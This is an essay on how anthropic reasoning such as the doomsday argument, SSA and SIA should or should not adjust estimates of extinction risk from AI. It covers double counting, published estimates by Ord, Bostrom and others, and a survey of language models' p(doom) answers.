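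Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), birth rank can override even very good statistical evidence about a hazard. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his 2002 book, Bostrom imagines Eve, one of the first two humans, who knows that having a child will lead to billions of descendants. She has extensive statistics showing that the risk of pregnancy is about one half. Under SSA, with all observers in the reference class, she should still put the risk below one in a billion. Leslie did not take the reasoning this far because of indeterminism, which also led him to discount his own forecast.

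Bostrom has shown that a person can accept both SSA and the Principal Principle without contradiction. It's less clear that birth rank counts as inadmissible evidence. The usual examples of such evidence, like having seen the coin, are obviously information about the result, but Joe's being first is information about the digit only if SSA is right. Thomas raises a similar doubt about Lewis himself, who appealed to inadmissible evidence in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, where a woman loses track of which day it is and then finds out. Thomas sees little difference between what she knows after finding out and what she knew before the experiment began, and so no independent reason why a known chance should apply at one time and not at the other.

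A frequency check also counts against Joe. Across ten thousand separate universes, each with one Joe and one device, about a thousand devices would output 0. If every Joe bet on 0, about nine thousand would lose. Bostrom defends SSA in a similar example by saying that the first humans are highly unusual, and that probabilistic reasoning will always mislead some unlucky people. He compares them to prisoners in a hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red. If all the prisoners bet that they're in a blue cell, ninety win. But the prisoners all have the same evidence, so the ten who lose are just unlucky. In Joe's case, the clones know that they came later, so only the original Joes have his evidence, and about nine in ten of them lose the bet.

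Bostrom calls Joe's second-guessing of quantum physics "deeply counterintuitive" and suggests looking for a version of SSA that avoids it, perhaps by allowing different reference classes in different cases. He admits that a modified SSA might no longer support the doomsday argument. That concession matters more for estimates of extinction risk than the reply about inadmissible evidence does. If the argument requires people to bet against fair quantum devices, and the version of SSA that avoids this no longer supports the argument, then the argument isn't a safe basis for revising any estimate.

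### How much of p(doom) is like a known chance?

The objections about chance protect an estimate of AI risk only to the extent that the estimate resembles a known chance. Nobody knows the chance of extinction from AI the way Joe knows his device. A p(doom) of 10% partly reflects uncertainty about facts that are already settled but unknown, such as how hard it is to make a very capable AI pursue the goals its designers intended (the alignment problem). It also reflects uncertainty about events that are still open, such as whether a particular company will cut short a safety test three years from now.

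Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, give a reason to treat these differently. They discuss a theory in which the universe is infinite and contains endless civilisations with every possible lifespan. Without using SIA, they treat us as random draws from all the people in those civilisations. Most of those people live in long-lived civilisations, which cancels the birth-rank update for our own civilisation, just as SIA does. Our civilisation's chance of dying early then equals the share of civilisations that do.

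Birth rank is still evidence about the share of civilisations that are short-lived. If long-lived civilisations were at all common, nearly everyone would live late in one, and we don't. So we should think that short-lived civilisations are more common than we had supposed, and that ours is more likely to be one. Knobe and colleagues call this universal doomsday, and illustrate it with asteroids. The number of asteroids in a typical solar system affects everyone, and birth rank makes a large number more likely. But whether one particular asteroid's orbit crosses ours isn't evidence about other solar systems, so its chance of hitting us should stay where astronomers put it. The probability that Northcott's asteroid hits us therefore stays at 0.5, even for people who think birth rank is powerful evidence.

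The difficulty of alignment seems comparable to the number of asteroids, a general condition rather than a fact about one case. If alignment is hard for us, it is presumably hard for every civilisation that builds advanced AI. Competitors may also commonly rush, since rivals anywhere would face similar incentives. A single decision by one chief executive is more like the orbit of a particular asteroid, because it is specific to our civilisation.

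The table shows how much this can matter. Each row describes someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10%, but the 10% breaks down differently in each row. "Hard" and "easy" refer to alignment, and the percentages in brackets are the share of civilisations like ours that would die out in each case. As before, a long future has a thousand times as many people as a short one, and AI is the only danger.

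| How the 10% is made up | After the update |
|---|---|
| The chance is 10% for every civilisation, and you are certain of it | 10% |
| 20% that alignment is hard (40% die out), 80% that it is easy (2.5% die out) | 13% |
| 10% that alignment is hard (91% die out), 90% that it is easy (1% die out) | 50% |
| 10% that alignment is hard (all die out), 90% that it is easy (none die out) | 99.1% |

The full Carter–Leslie update appears only in the last row, where the outcome depends entirely on a settled fact rather than on luck or choice. The estimate hardly moves in the second row, where most civilisations survive even if the answer about alignment is unfavourable. That row seems closer to what most people mean by a 10% risk, because they usually think effort and policy will make some difference however hard the problem is.

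This more moderate update requires many civilisations to exist. If humans are the only observers who will ever exist, nothing cancels the shift for our own species, and every row becomes 99.1%. Bostrom accepts the cancellation when both long-lived and short-lived species exist, but he mentions in his FAQ an anthropic objection to assuming that they do. If there were so many long-lived species, we would expect to be living late in one of them. Knobe and colleagues infer from the fact that we aren't that long-lived civilisations are rare.

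Thomas would leave all four rows at 10%. When people don't know the chances and judge only that one outcome is as likely as another, he asks what they took for granted in making that judgement. If they imagined knowing nothing about who or when they are, the doomsday argument works, but hardly anyone has a clear idea of what would be likely from that position. If they took their own place in history for granted, as people usually do, their judgement already accounts for birth rank. A researcher thinking about how hard alignment is will normally do so as somebody living at the start of the century's AI boom, so on this view their p(doom) needs no further adjustment for birth rank.

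His view is more persuasive for open events than for settled facts. A judgement about an open event can be checked against a known chance, and people who depart from that chance lose bets, as Joe does. There is no such check for settled facts, where his view depends on one reading of the researcher's 10%, though the researcher may never have considered which reading is right. Someone who rejects SIA and believes that many other civilisations exist still has some reason to raise the part of p(doom) that comes from not knowing how hard alignment is.

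A person can judge roughly how much birth rank should raise their estimate of extinction from AI by imagining a thousand civilisations at our stage and asking how many of them AI will destroy. If the answer is "about a hundred", the estimate should stay near 10%. If it is "probably none, but possibly all of them", birth rank could raise the estimate substantially. The doomsday argument would therefore raise the estimate much more for a researcher who thinks alignment will turn out to be either hopeless or automatic than for a colleague with the same initial estimate who expects the outcome to depend on luck and on who is in charge.

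## Avoiding counting the same evidence twice

Someone who decides that birth rank should raise their p(doom) still has to avoid *double counting*, which means letting one piece of evidence change an estimate more than once. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, so using a ratio of 1,000 twice has the same effect as using a ratio of a million once. Double counting usually raises estimates of extinction risk, though some forms lower them.

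### Starting from a number that already includes birth rank

The simplest mistake is to apply the doomsday argument to an estimate that already includes it. Leslie's estimate went from 5% to 40%, which multiplies the odds by about 12.7. A reader who takes the 40% for Leslie's view of the dangers alone, and multiplies the odds by 12.7 again, gets 89%.

The remedy is to go back to the 5%. If an author gives only the final figure, you can recover the earlier estimate by dividing the odds by the factor, but only if you know the factor. In 1999 Leslie gave humans "a good chance" of surviving five centuries "despite Carter's disturbing argument", so he had apparently taken birth rank into account already. But "a good chance" is too vague for anyone to work out what his estimate would have been from the dangers alone.

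Someone's p(doom) could already reflect the doomsday argument even if they have never written about birth rank. They may have read about the argument once and become a little more pessimistic without keeping track of why. The best check is to ask what estimate they would have given if they had never heard of it.

Leslie's figure can also lead to a mistake in the other direction. His 40% seems to include a large discount for an undetermined future, equivalent to giving the argument about a 38% chance of working. If you share that doubt and average his 40% with the 5%, again giving the argument a 38% chance, you get 18%, which is too low because it counts the same doubt twice. You can account for the doubt either by discounting the factor or by averaging the results.

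### Updating each hazard separately

Suppose there is a 10% risk of extinction from AI, a 3% risk of extinction from some other catastrophe, and an 87% chance of a long future with a thousand times as many people. Updating each risk separately by a factor of 1,000 gives two probabilities that add up to more than 100%, which is impossible.

| Future | Prior | Each risk updated alone | All updated together |
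|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 10% | 99.1% | 76.4% |
| Another catastrophe causes extinction | 3% | 96.9% | 22.9% |
| Long future | 87% | (not calculated) | 0.7% |

The two risks in the third column add up to 196% because each was calculated as if every other outcome were a long future. The calculation for AI cuts the probability of the other catastrophe by a factor of 1,000, and the calculation for the other catastrophe cuts the probability of AI extinction by the same factor. To update them together, you multiply the probabilities of both short futures by 1,000, leave the probability of the long one alone, and rescale all three so that they add up to 100%.

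Dividing the dangers more finely makes the mistake worse. If you split the 10% for AI into ten scenarios of 1% each and update them one at a time, every scenario rises to 91%, for a total of 910%.

Leslie didn't combine the separate risks because he knew that totals could go wrong. Bracewell objected in Times Higher Education that an actuary would have combined them, which is right for hazard-based estimates. If the two dangers are independent, multiplying the 90% chance of surviving one by the 97% chance of surviving the other gives an 87.3% chance of surviving both. With this method, the total risk can never exceed 100%.

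But the actuary has to finish calculating before the birth-rank update begins. Applying Bracewell's method to the figures in the table's third column gives a survival chance of about 0.03%. That is a possible probability, so the error isn't obvious, but the figure is more than twenty times too low because birth rank was counted twice. A total below 100% therefore doesn't prove that the calculation is sound.

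### Mogensen's argument from importance

Double counting is harder to spot when two arguments look different but rely on the same fact. One example is the argument Mogensen makes in *Doomsday rings twice* after rejecting the argument from birth rank.

He starts from a view he finds in Leslie, the astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit. Humans have recently become able to destroy themselves, and may soon be able to settle other planets and so make their survival much more secure. Sagan called the present era "the time of perils". If this view is right, people alive now have unusual power over the whole future. Earlier generations couldn't foresee how their actions would affect it, and later ones will have much less at stake.

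Mogensen measures a person's importance by the most consequential action available to them. To calculate how consequential an action is, you take each difference it might make to the total value of human history, for better or worse, weight it by its probability, and add up the results. Someone who could have lowered the risk of extinction but didn't therefore still counts as very important.

He then supposes that 10 billion people live through the dangerous period and that nobody before or after them is as important. Those 10 billion are 10% of all humans if only 100 billion ever live, but 0.01% if 100 trillion do. A randomly drawn person is therefore a thousand times more likely to be this important if humanity dies out soon, and a 5% risk again rises to about 98%.

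Mogensen rejects birth rank because "I am here now" already contains any information it could provide about the length of the future. He thinks importance is different, because you could know that you occupy this place and time, and that nobody else does, without knowing that the place is Earth or that the time is dangerous. So he treats location and importance as two pieces of evidence, each contributing a factor of 1,000.

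Mogensen therefore warns against counting SIA twice. If you start from a 5% risk, or odds of 1 to 19, the effects of SIA and our location ("I am here now") cancel as before, and our importance then raises the odds to 1,000 to 19, or about 98%. SIA supplies only one factor of 1,000, and since that factor already cancels the effect of location, it can't also cancel the effect of importance. Mogensen adds that if we had somehow learned of our importance first, SIA would have cancelled that effect, and location would have raised the risk instead.

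He is right that SIA can be used only once. But his own numbers imply that location and importance together provide only one factor of 1,000. On his account, if you know your location, you know that you are not one of the people who exist only if humanity has a long future, which in his example means you are among the first 100 billion people. The next table shows how much your importance adds to that.

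| What you learn | Probability if 100 billion ever live | Probability if 100 trillion ever live | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are among the first 100 billion | Certain | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| You are important, given that you are among the first 100 billion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| Both together | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |

All 10 billion important people are among the first 100 billion whether the future is short or long. Once you know that you are in that larger group, learning that you are important favours neither hypothesis. By Mogensen's reasoning, your exact birth rank adds no evidence once you know your location, for the same reason. Someone who accepts SIA should therefore end with a 5% probability of a short future, and someone who rejects it should end with 98%, as before. Multiplying by both factors without SIA would count the same evidence twice and give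 99.998%.

Our importance could provide additional evidence if the two futures differed in how many people alive today are important. If aligning AI is easy, for example, humanity will probably survive and few of us can affect the outcome much. Learning that we are important would then be evidence that alignment is hard. But we would have to learn this from evidence about AI, which a hazard-based estimate already uses.

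Mogensen leans towards a different solution, which is to become much less confident that anything we do affects the long-run future. If we are nearly powerless, we aren't unusually important, and there is nothing surprising to explain. He also considers the possibility that the risk of extinction never falls, so later generations are as exposed as we are. At a constant 15% per century, humanity would have a better than even chance of dying out within 450 years and a 99% chance within 3,000.

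A person can also use the surprise of being so important as evidence only once. *The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022) replies to the philosopher Will MacAskill, who had argued that our era is very unlikely to be especially influential. If MacAskill convinces you to cut your estimate of your own influence until your position looks ordinary, you can't then raise p(doom) on the grounds that your position is surprising.

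People who accept SIA can double count in a way that makes them too optimistic. Mogensen's screening-off argument may persuade them to leave birth rank out of the calculation. If they also leave out location but still apply SIA, nothing offsets SIA's factor of 1,000, and a 5% risk of extinction falls to about 0.005%.

### Elapsed time

Gott's rule uses the age of humanity instead of the number of births. If there is a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95% of our species' history, there is a 95% chance that the time remaining is between 1/39 and 39 times the time elapsed. For a species 200,000 years old, that means between about 5,100 years and 7.8 million years. According to Books in Canada, Gott applies a different statistical argument from Leslie's but relies on the same Copernican principle, that we shouldn't assume we occupy a special position.

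You can apply the same rule to births. 117 billion people have been born so far, and 1/39 of that is 3 billion, or about 23 years of births at current rates. So the version based on births gives a 2.5% chance that the last human birth will come within 23 years, while the version based on time gives the same chance for the next 5,100 years. They differ because so many of the people who have ever lived were born recently.

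Birth rank and elapsed time should not be counted as separate evidence, because both measure how early we are if humanity has a long future. If you know your birth rank and roughly how many people were born in each period, you can work out when you live, so elapsed time adds nothing to an update that already uses birth rank. Someone who starts with a 1% estimate of near-term extinction and multiplies the odds by 1,000 for birth rank reaches 91%. Multiplying by another 1,000 for elapsed time would wrongly take them to 99.99%.

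Leslie's calculation also should not start from a result of Gott's rule. In the births version of the rule, if *r* people have been born so far, the chance that the total will exceed *N* is *r*/*N*. That gives a 50% chance that the total will at least double and a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. Dividing by the total number of births again, as the Carter–Leslie update requires, changes the formula to (*r*/*N*)². The chances fall to 25% and 1%, although we have learned nothing new. Simpson gets a 13% risk of extinction by 2100 from a similar formula, and a second update would raise it to roughly 24%.

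### The silent sky

Katja Grace's argument starts with the absence of any sign of aliens, which is evidence that our birth rank doesn't give us. The *Great Filter* is the step between dead matter and a civilisation that spreads through space that is hard enough to get past that it would explain this absence. Grace uses SIA to conclude that it probably lies ahead of us.

The lack of any sign of alien civilizations is separate evidence from birth rank, so using both need not be double counting. But it is a mistake to switch rules between them. Someone who rejects SIA in order to multiply by Leslie's factor, then accepts it in order to add Grace's warning, is using SIA only where it makes the future look worse. Choosing one rule at the start and applying it to both pieces of evidence avoids this.

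Even then, nobody has a good number to multiply by. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, tried to trace a 2006 working paper by the statistician Robert Pisani, which several sources cite for an estimate of extinction risk based on the Great Filter. Pisani never published it, and they could not find a copy online. It is also unclear how much of any such update should apply to AI risk, because machines that had wiped out their makers might spread through space themselves, and we don't see them either.

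### Catastrophes nobody could have survived to observe

Researchers often estimate natural risks from the historical record, for example by counting past eruptions. But our past could not include a catastrophe that ended all life on Earth, however likely such catastrophes were. Beard and colleagues call this gap in the record an "anthropic shadow" and complain that most estimates ignore it. *A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin, 2022) estimates that correcting for it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases, which still leaves millions of years.

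The philosopher Teruji Thomas, whose work on objective chance blocks the doomsday argument, also rejects the correction. He argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the shadow does not bias our estimates. A user called trammell gives a simple example in the comments on Rose (2024), a forum post about the paper that shares its title. A world lasts for one or two periods, with one observer in each. The risk of extinction at the end of the first period is either 50% or zero, and you think these equally likely. If you find yourself in the second period, your probability that the risk was 50% should fall from 1/2 to 1/3, because survival was half as likely under that hypothesis as under zero risk. A dry day would lower your confidence in a 50% daily chance of rain by the same amount, if you had thought a zero chance equally likely.

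SSA and SIA both give 1/3. To stay at 1/2, you would have to ignore survival on the ground that you couldn't have observed anything else, which neither rule allows.

SIA and SSA do disagree when the world might last beyond the observer's own period. In another of trammell's examples, the risk is either 50% or 10% per period and the world lasts for at most three periods. For an observer in the second period, SIA puts the probability of the higher risk at 36% and SSA puts it at 40%. The four-point difference is the doomsday shift. It arises because the observer could have been in a third period if the world lasts that long, which is less likely if the risk is high. Someone who applies the shadow correction stays at 50%, and adding the doomsday shift then takes them to 54%. They have raised their estimate of the risk twice because of their position as an observer, and SSA supports only the doomsday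 shift.

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, objected that the shadow returns if there are several planets. With two planets and two periods, SSA gives 38.5% and SIA gives 35.7%, even for someone in the final period. But trammell attributed this gap to the doomsday argument as well, and Finnveden found the reply convincing. They agreed that a shadow would probably appear if you compared yourself only with people at a particular stage of a young civilisation's history, but neither knew of anyone who had argued for such a reference class.

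Anthropic shadow matters little for p(doom), because the geological record contains no advanced AI. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates appear in the database by Aird (2020), puts the total natural risk to humanity's future by 2120 at about 0.01% and the risk from unaligned AI at about 10%. Even if correcting for the shadow multiplied the natural risk by a hundred, it would be about 1%, a tenth of his estimate for AI.

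### Averages of published estimates

A person without a p(doom) of their own may start from an average of other people's, but that can go wrong if some of those estimates already rely on the doomsday argument. Aird's database, last updated in May 2020, has a section on total risk from all causes, where Aird converts eight of the estimates to a risk per century and gives their mean and median. Three of the eight come from the doomsday argument: Leslie's, Simpson's and one from a 2009 book by W. Wells.

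Leaving out those three hardly changes the average, because their own mean happens to be 18.2%. But Leslie's estimate is better replaced than deleted, since we know his hazard-based figure, about 1% per century. The last row of the table includes that figure instead.

| Estimates included | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 18.2% | 17.6% |
| Without Leslie, Wells and Simpson | 18.2% | 17.0% |
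| Without Wells and Simpson, and with Leslie's 5% in place of his 30% | 15.3% | 9.1% |

The median nearly halves because there are so few figures and some are very far apart. Applying Leslie's factor of 12.7 would raise a median of 17.6% to 73% and one of 9.1% to 56%.

Aird's conversions to risk per century are another problem. Spreading Leslie's 30% evenly over 500 years gives 6.9% per century, but Leslie expected the next 150 years to be the most dangerous. If the whole 30% fell within that period, the risk in the first century would be about 21%. Gott's entry has no per-century figure, so the average leaves it out. Including it would be misleading, because its 5% is the chance that humanity will last either less than 5,100 years or more than 7.8 million years, and half of that 5% belongs to the longer outcome.

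The same argument can also be reported with different numbers. Aird lists Simpson's estimate as 0.2% a year, Beard and colleagues cite it as a 20% chance of not surviving the next century, and Simpson's own forecast is 13% by 2100. A reader who found these figures in different places might mistake them for three studies that roughly agree. Aird also warns that even estimates by different people are unlikely to be very independent, since many of those people had probably seen one another's.

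An argument about our place in history may have lowered another of the estimates, MacAskill's 1% for this century. The estimate comes from a podcast episode that also covered the hinge of history. If his doubts about our era's influence contributed to it, it isn't based purely on hazards either, but Aird doesn't record how MacAskill reached it.

The AI section is a safer source for p(doom) because Aird marks none of its estimates as derived from the doomsday argument. But the database has no column for whether an estimator took birth rank into account, so some of these estimates may still reflect it.

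### What the prior should contain, and when to update it

A prior for the doomsday argument should reflect everything you know about the dangers, including how hard alignment looks, what humanity has already survived and where birth rates are heading. It should leave out your birth rank, the age of the species and any inference from how special our century seems. It should include other people's estimates only to the extent that they rest on evidence about the dangers.

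Northcott thinks the doomsday argument can escape his objection about trumping only if we consider birth rank before any evidence about the world. Beard and colleagues describe Leslie as using the argument to inform a prior, which sounds like Northcott's order, but Leslie describes in his article surveying the dangers before updating on birth rank.

Northcott concedes that the order in which you consider the evidence doesn't change the final probability. Suppose you start with a 50% probability of a short future, the evidence about hazards favours a long future by 9 to 1, and birth rank favours a short one by 1,000 to 1. If you take the hazards first, the probability falls to 10% and then rises to 99.1%, and if you take birth rank first, it rises to 99.9% and then falls to 99.1%.

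His order is hard to follow literally. Demographers had to estimate how many people have ever been born, so birth rank is itself evidence about the world. And no one can remember what they thought of AI before they knew anything about it. Leslie's order is more practical because people can begin with the estimate they already hold.

The two orders give the same result only if each likelihood ratio is calculated given the evidence already used. Importance has a ratio of 1,000 by itself but a ratio of 1 after location, so a person who uses 1,000 for both will get the wrong answer in either order. The order would also matter if, as Northcott believes, evidence about a hazard overrode any evidence considered before it.

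The order also matters for anyone who is unsure whether the argument works and averages the estimates with and without it along the way. With the same numbers and a 40% credence in the argument, using the evidence about hazards first gives a weighted average of 99.1% and 10%, which is 46%. Using birth rank first gives a weighted average of 99.9% and 50%, which is 70%, and the evidence about hazards then lowers that to 21%.

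The answers differ because the second calculation implicitly treats good news about hazards as evidence against the doomsday argument, which had led you to expect bad news. That makes sense only if evidence about AI can confirm or refute a rule for reasoning. If it can't, the better method is to keep two separate estimates, one with birth rank and one without, and average them only at the end.

### A checklist

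1. Write down a hazard-based estimate for every way that humanity could die out soon, and ask of each figure whether birth rank has already gone into it.
2. Decide whether you accept SIA, and keep to that decision for every argument from our position in history.
3. Count our early position once, whether you describe it as birth rank, elapsed time or importance.
4. Put all the futures into one calculation.
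5. If you doubt that the argument works, average at the end, and don't shrink the likelihood ratio for the same doubt.
6. When you publish the result, give the figure from before the update as well, so that nobody else updates it again.

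## What existential-risk researchers do with the argument

Researchers who estimate the risk of extinction from AI hardly ever use the doomsday argument, so their figures can usually serve as hazard-based estimates. A few people who study existential risk have explained why they leave it out, and a few others use it to estimate the risk from all causes together. Most don't mention it, but their silence is only weak evidence that the argument fails, because some of them may never have heard of it.

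### Bostrom's direct and indirect evidence

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom describes two ways to estimate humanity's chances of survival. The direct way is to list everything that could go wrong, give each disaster a probability and subtract the total from one. This takes a lot of guessing about technology, such as whether superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will arrive before advanced nanotechnology. The indirect way starts from general facts about the world. Bostrom knows of only a few that help, but he values them because using them takes far less guessing.

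The doomsday argument is one of his indirect grounds, along with these:

- **The silent sky.** Bostrom thinks the absence of aliens currently tells us little about our future, because the improbable step that explains it may lie in our evolutionary past. Finding independently evolved life on another planet would be bad news, since it would suggest that the early steps are easy and the hard one is still ahead.
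- **The simulation argument.** People who don't believe they live in a computer simulation must accept one of two things. Either civilisations like ours almost never become much more advanced, or almost none of the advanced ones run many simulations of their ancestors. Bostrom calls this conclusion pessimistic because it rules out many good futures.
- **Bias.** Films seldom show humanity dying out suddenly with nobody to replace it, as that makes a poor story. People may therefore underestimate how likely such an ending is.

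Bostrom gives the doomsday argument no weight. He says that it may be theoretically sound, but that our situation fails to meet some of its conditions, so "applying it to our actual case would be a mistake". Olum and Mogensen go further and deny that birth rank should change anyone's estimate of how long humanity will last, whereas Bostrom leaves open that the reasoning could work for observers in some other situation.

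Overall, Bostrom concludes that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate may be considerably higher. He calls this a subjective opinion and sets no time limit. The figure covers extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically limits the potential of intelligent life from Earth, including a permanent halt to technological progress. Our birth rank would be evidence against any such disaster after which people kept having children for a very long time.

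The 25% therefore excludes the doomsday argument but isn't based only on the hazards, because Bostrom says the indirect arguments add "important constraints" to the direct evidence. The simulation argument even affects AI's place in his list of possible causes of sudden extinction, which he ranks roughly by probability. A badly programmed superintelligence comes fourth, just behind the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. He doesn't say how much the indirect arguments change his estimate, so readers can't work out what it would be from the hazards alone.

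### A review of 67 claims

Beard and colleagues reviewed methods for quantifying existential risk and collected 67 numerical claims covering 13 kinds of hazard. They sorted the methods behind these claims, and some that nobody had yet tried on existential risk, into ten groups and rated each group on four criteria. *Rigour* is how well a method uses the limited evidence available. *Uncertainty* is how well it measures and reports what we don't know. *Accessibility* is whether a small research group could carry out the method. *Utility* is whether the results help people set policy and explain the risk to others.

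The ratings run from Very Low to High. The doomsday argument belongs to a group called analytical approaches, along with the simulation argument and the Great Filter. The table compares that group with some of the others.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical approaches, including the doomsday argument | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low |
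| Simple models based on historical data | Low | Low | High | Low |
| One person's judgement | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
| Surveys that average expert opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | High/Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very Low | High |

Beard and colleagues think the doomsday argument is popular partly because it is so easy to use. They complain that people have drawn very different conclusions from it, depending on the version they choose and on their assumptions about how many humans will live and when the danger will peak. Authors could show how much these choices matter by repeating the calculation under different assumptions, but Beard and colleagues found that they seldom do.

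These ratings are informal. The low mark for rigour fits Gott's method, which does not use evidence about the dangers, better than it fits the Carter–Leslie version. But the Carter–Leslie version also handles uncertainty badly, because its answer depends on a choice between SSA and SIA that no data can settle.

The same table also reflects poorly on estimates of AI risk. Every source on AI in the review relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. The table gives one person's judgement the same mark as the doomsday argument for handling uncertainty, and only a slightly better one for utility. So a researcher who leaves out birth rank because the doomsday argument is a poor method can't claim that p(doom) comes from a much better one.

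Beard and colleagues accept the doomsday argument for one purpose, informing a prior. In most sciences, evidence eventually outweighs the prior, but evidence about extinction is scarce, so the prior still matters a lot. They therefore think any technique that improves it could be very useful. They say Leslie and Wells have used the argument this way.

This concession is hard to reconcile with the ratings. If the prior has an unusually large influence on the result, a method rated Very Low for rigour is a poor source for it, unless every alternative is worse. Birth rank is equally strong evidence whether it is used first or later, so anyone who distrusts the argument as a forecast has equal reason to distrust it as a starting point.

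### Baum's reply

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, accepts much of the review in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (2020) and re-examines its ten methods. He finds that easier methods tend to give worse results. The doomsday argument fits this pattern, since it takes a few minutes to apply and ties for the lowest marks in the table.

Baum also adds a distinction that the review had mostly set aside. The probability of an existential catastrophe from some event is

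*P* = *P*₁ × *P*₂,

where *P*₁ is the probability that the event happens and *P*₂ is the probability that, if it does, the harm is severe enough. Estimating *P*₂ is a separate job, since it depends on how well the survivors cope. A 10% risk of extinction from AI might consist of a 20% chance of a major AI disaster and a 50% chance that such a disaster kills everyone.

With a ratio of 1,000 and no other dangers, the doomsday argument raises the chance of extinction from 10% to 99.1%. The chance of a major disaster rises from 20% to 99.2%, and the chance that it kills everyone rises from 50% to 99.9%. Someone who had carefully studied how survivors might cope would have to abandon those findings without having learned anything about survivors. Baum follows the review in setting the threshold for severity at the collapse of civilisation. Birth rank is much weaker evidence about collapse, because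 people could recover from it.

Baum wrote in his institute's newsletter that many decisions could depend on how researchers quantify these risks. But he argues in the reply that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability, and that analysts should aim to support real decisions. This may be a reason to leave birth rank out even if the doomsday argument is valid, since a correct probability doesn't always help people choose between two safety measures.

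In their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox accept that better methods are usually harder to use, but think researchers could easily make better use of the methods they already have. For the doomsday argument, one easy improvement would be to repeat the calculation with different assumptions and publish all the results, as their earlier review described.

### How Ord reached one in ten

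The best-known estimate of existential risk from AI is probably Toby Ord's one in ten, from *The Precipice* (2020). In the book, Ord describes reaching the figure roughly as follows, without using birth rank. He starts from the overall view of AI experts that there is about a one in two chance of AI surpassing humans at almost every task within the century. He then judges how likely it is that humanity would lose control of its future as a result, which has to be about one in five to give his estimate of one in ten.

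Anthropic reasoning has more bearing on Ord's argument about natural risks. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post, reports that he infers from humanity's long survival that the natural risk of extinction must be very low. As an illustration, if the natural risk had been 1% per century, our species would have had about a two in a billion chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 0.1% per century, the chance would have been about 14%.

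Bostrom warned in 2002 against reading too much into a record of survival, because of what is now called the anthropic shadow. Thomas later argued that the record needs no correction. Their disagreement doesn't affect Ord's estimate of the risk from AI.

Ord's risk estimates would be much higher if he had applied the doomsday argument in full. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives his total risk as about one in six, of which AI contributes ten percentage points. If every catastrophe he has in mind means extinction, and survival leads to a thousand times as many people, then updating all the dangers together would raise the risk from AI from 10% to about 60% and the other risks from 7% to 40%. The chance of a long future would be 0.5%.

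Ord says that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. The forum post calls that margin surprisingly narrow. An increase from 10% to 60% is sixfold, twice what the margin allows, so the margin would have been too small if Ord had given the doomsday argument a substantial chance of being right. But he may have meant it to cover only uncertainty about the dangers themselves.

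Ord's figures also need care as a starting point for the update. *The Economics of p(doom)* calls his one in six a probability of human extinction by 2100, but in his table it is the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, which includes unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. According to the forum post, the AI entry is also ambiguous, since it might cover only AI that pursues its own goals or also powerful AI that obeys malicious people. Birth rank raises the probability only of outcomes in which few more people are born.

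### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent writing on AI risk rarely explains how the author derived a probability from the evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says that no standard method exists and describes each p(doom) as a personal judgement about how soon advanced AI will arrive, how hard alignment is, how well institutions can govern AI and how AI might fail. These factors all concern AI and the people developing it.

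In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains his starting points in more detail than most, including how he came to take the subject seriously. Jacob Tsimerman had announced, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman later asked Gowers to join the scientific advisory panel of a new institute. Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, and decided to read up on the arguments.

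Gowers presents the essay mainly as a reaction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He also plans to discuss a paper by Tsimerman and Andrew Critch that classifies the ways AI might kill everyone and gives an example of each. He first asks whether an AI can want anything, a question that was the basis of his own scepticism in early 2025. These starting points all concern what AI systems might be like and what they might do, and none involves birth rank.

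Gowers says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular view. That would matter to a defender of the doomsday argument, because birth rank most affects the estimates of people who can't tell whether the danger is real.

*The Economics of p(doom)* uses estimates of AI risk without taking any position on how people should calculate them. It combines the estimates with a model of economic growth and divides p(doom) into four component probabilities. It reports no historical precedents or even close analogies to learn from, and no known attempt to ask experts to estimate the four components. It therefore takes overall p(doom) figures from a public list of what well-known people have said. If one of those people had included birth rank in their estimate without saying so, that reasoning would enter the economic model unnoticed.

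For many estimates we have only the number, but its size can suggest whether someone applied the doomsday argument. Someone who applied a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and ended up at 10% must have started with a risk of only about one in 9,000. Few people who work on AI risk and say 10% can have started that low, so few can have applied the argument in full. A discounted version is harder to rule out, because with Leslie's factor of 12.7, a final figure of 10% implies a starting point of about 0.9%, which is an ordinary view of AI risk.

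The same test works on AI systems' estimates. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers a standard survey question about human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. If the doomsday argument multiplies the odds by 1,000, even an answer of 15.8% implies a starting risk of about one in 5,300. Unless the models started from an extremely low risk, nearly all their answers must leave out the full update. Kauk also found that letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates. The models learned from much of the same human writing about AI risk, so their answers shouldn't count as 241 independent opinions.

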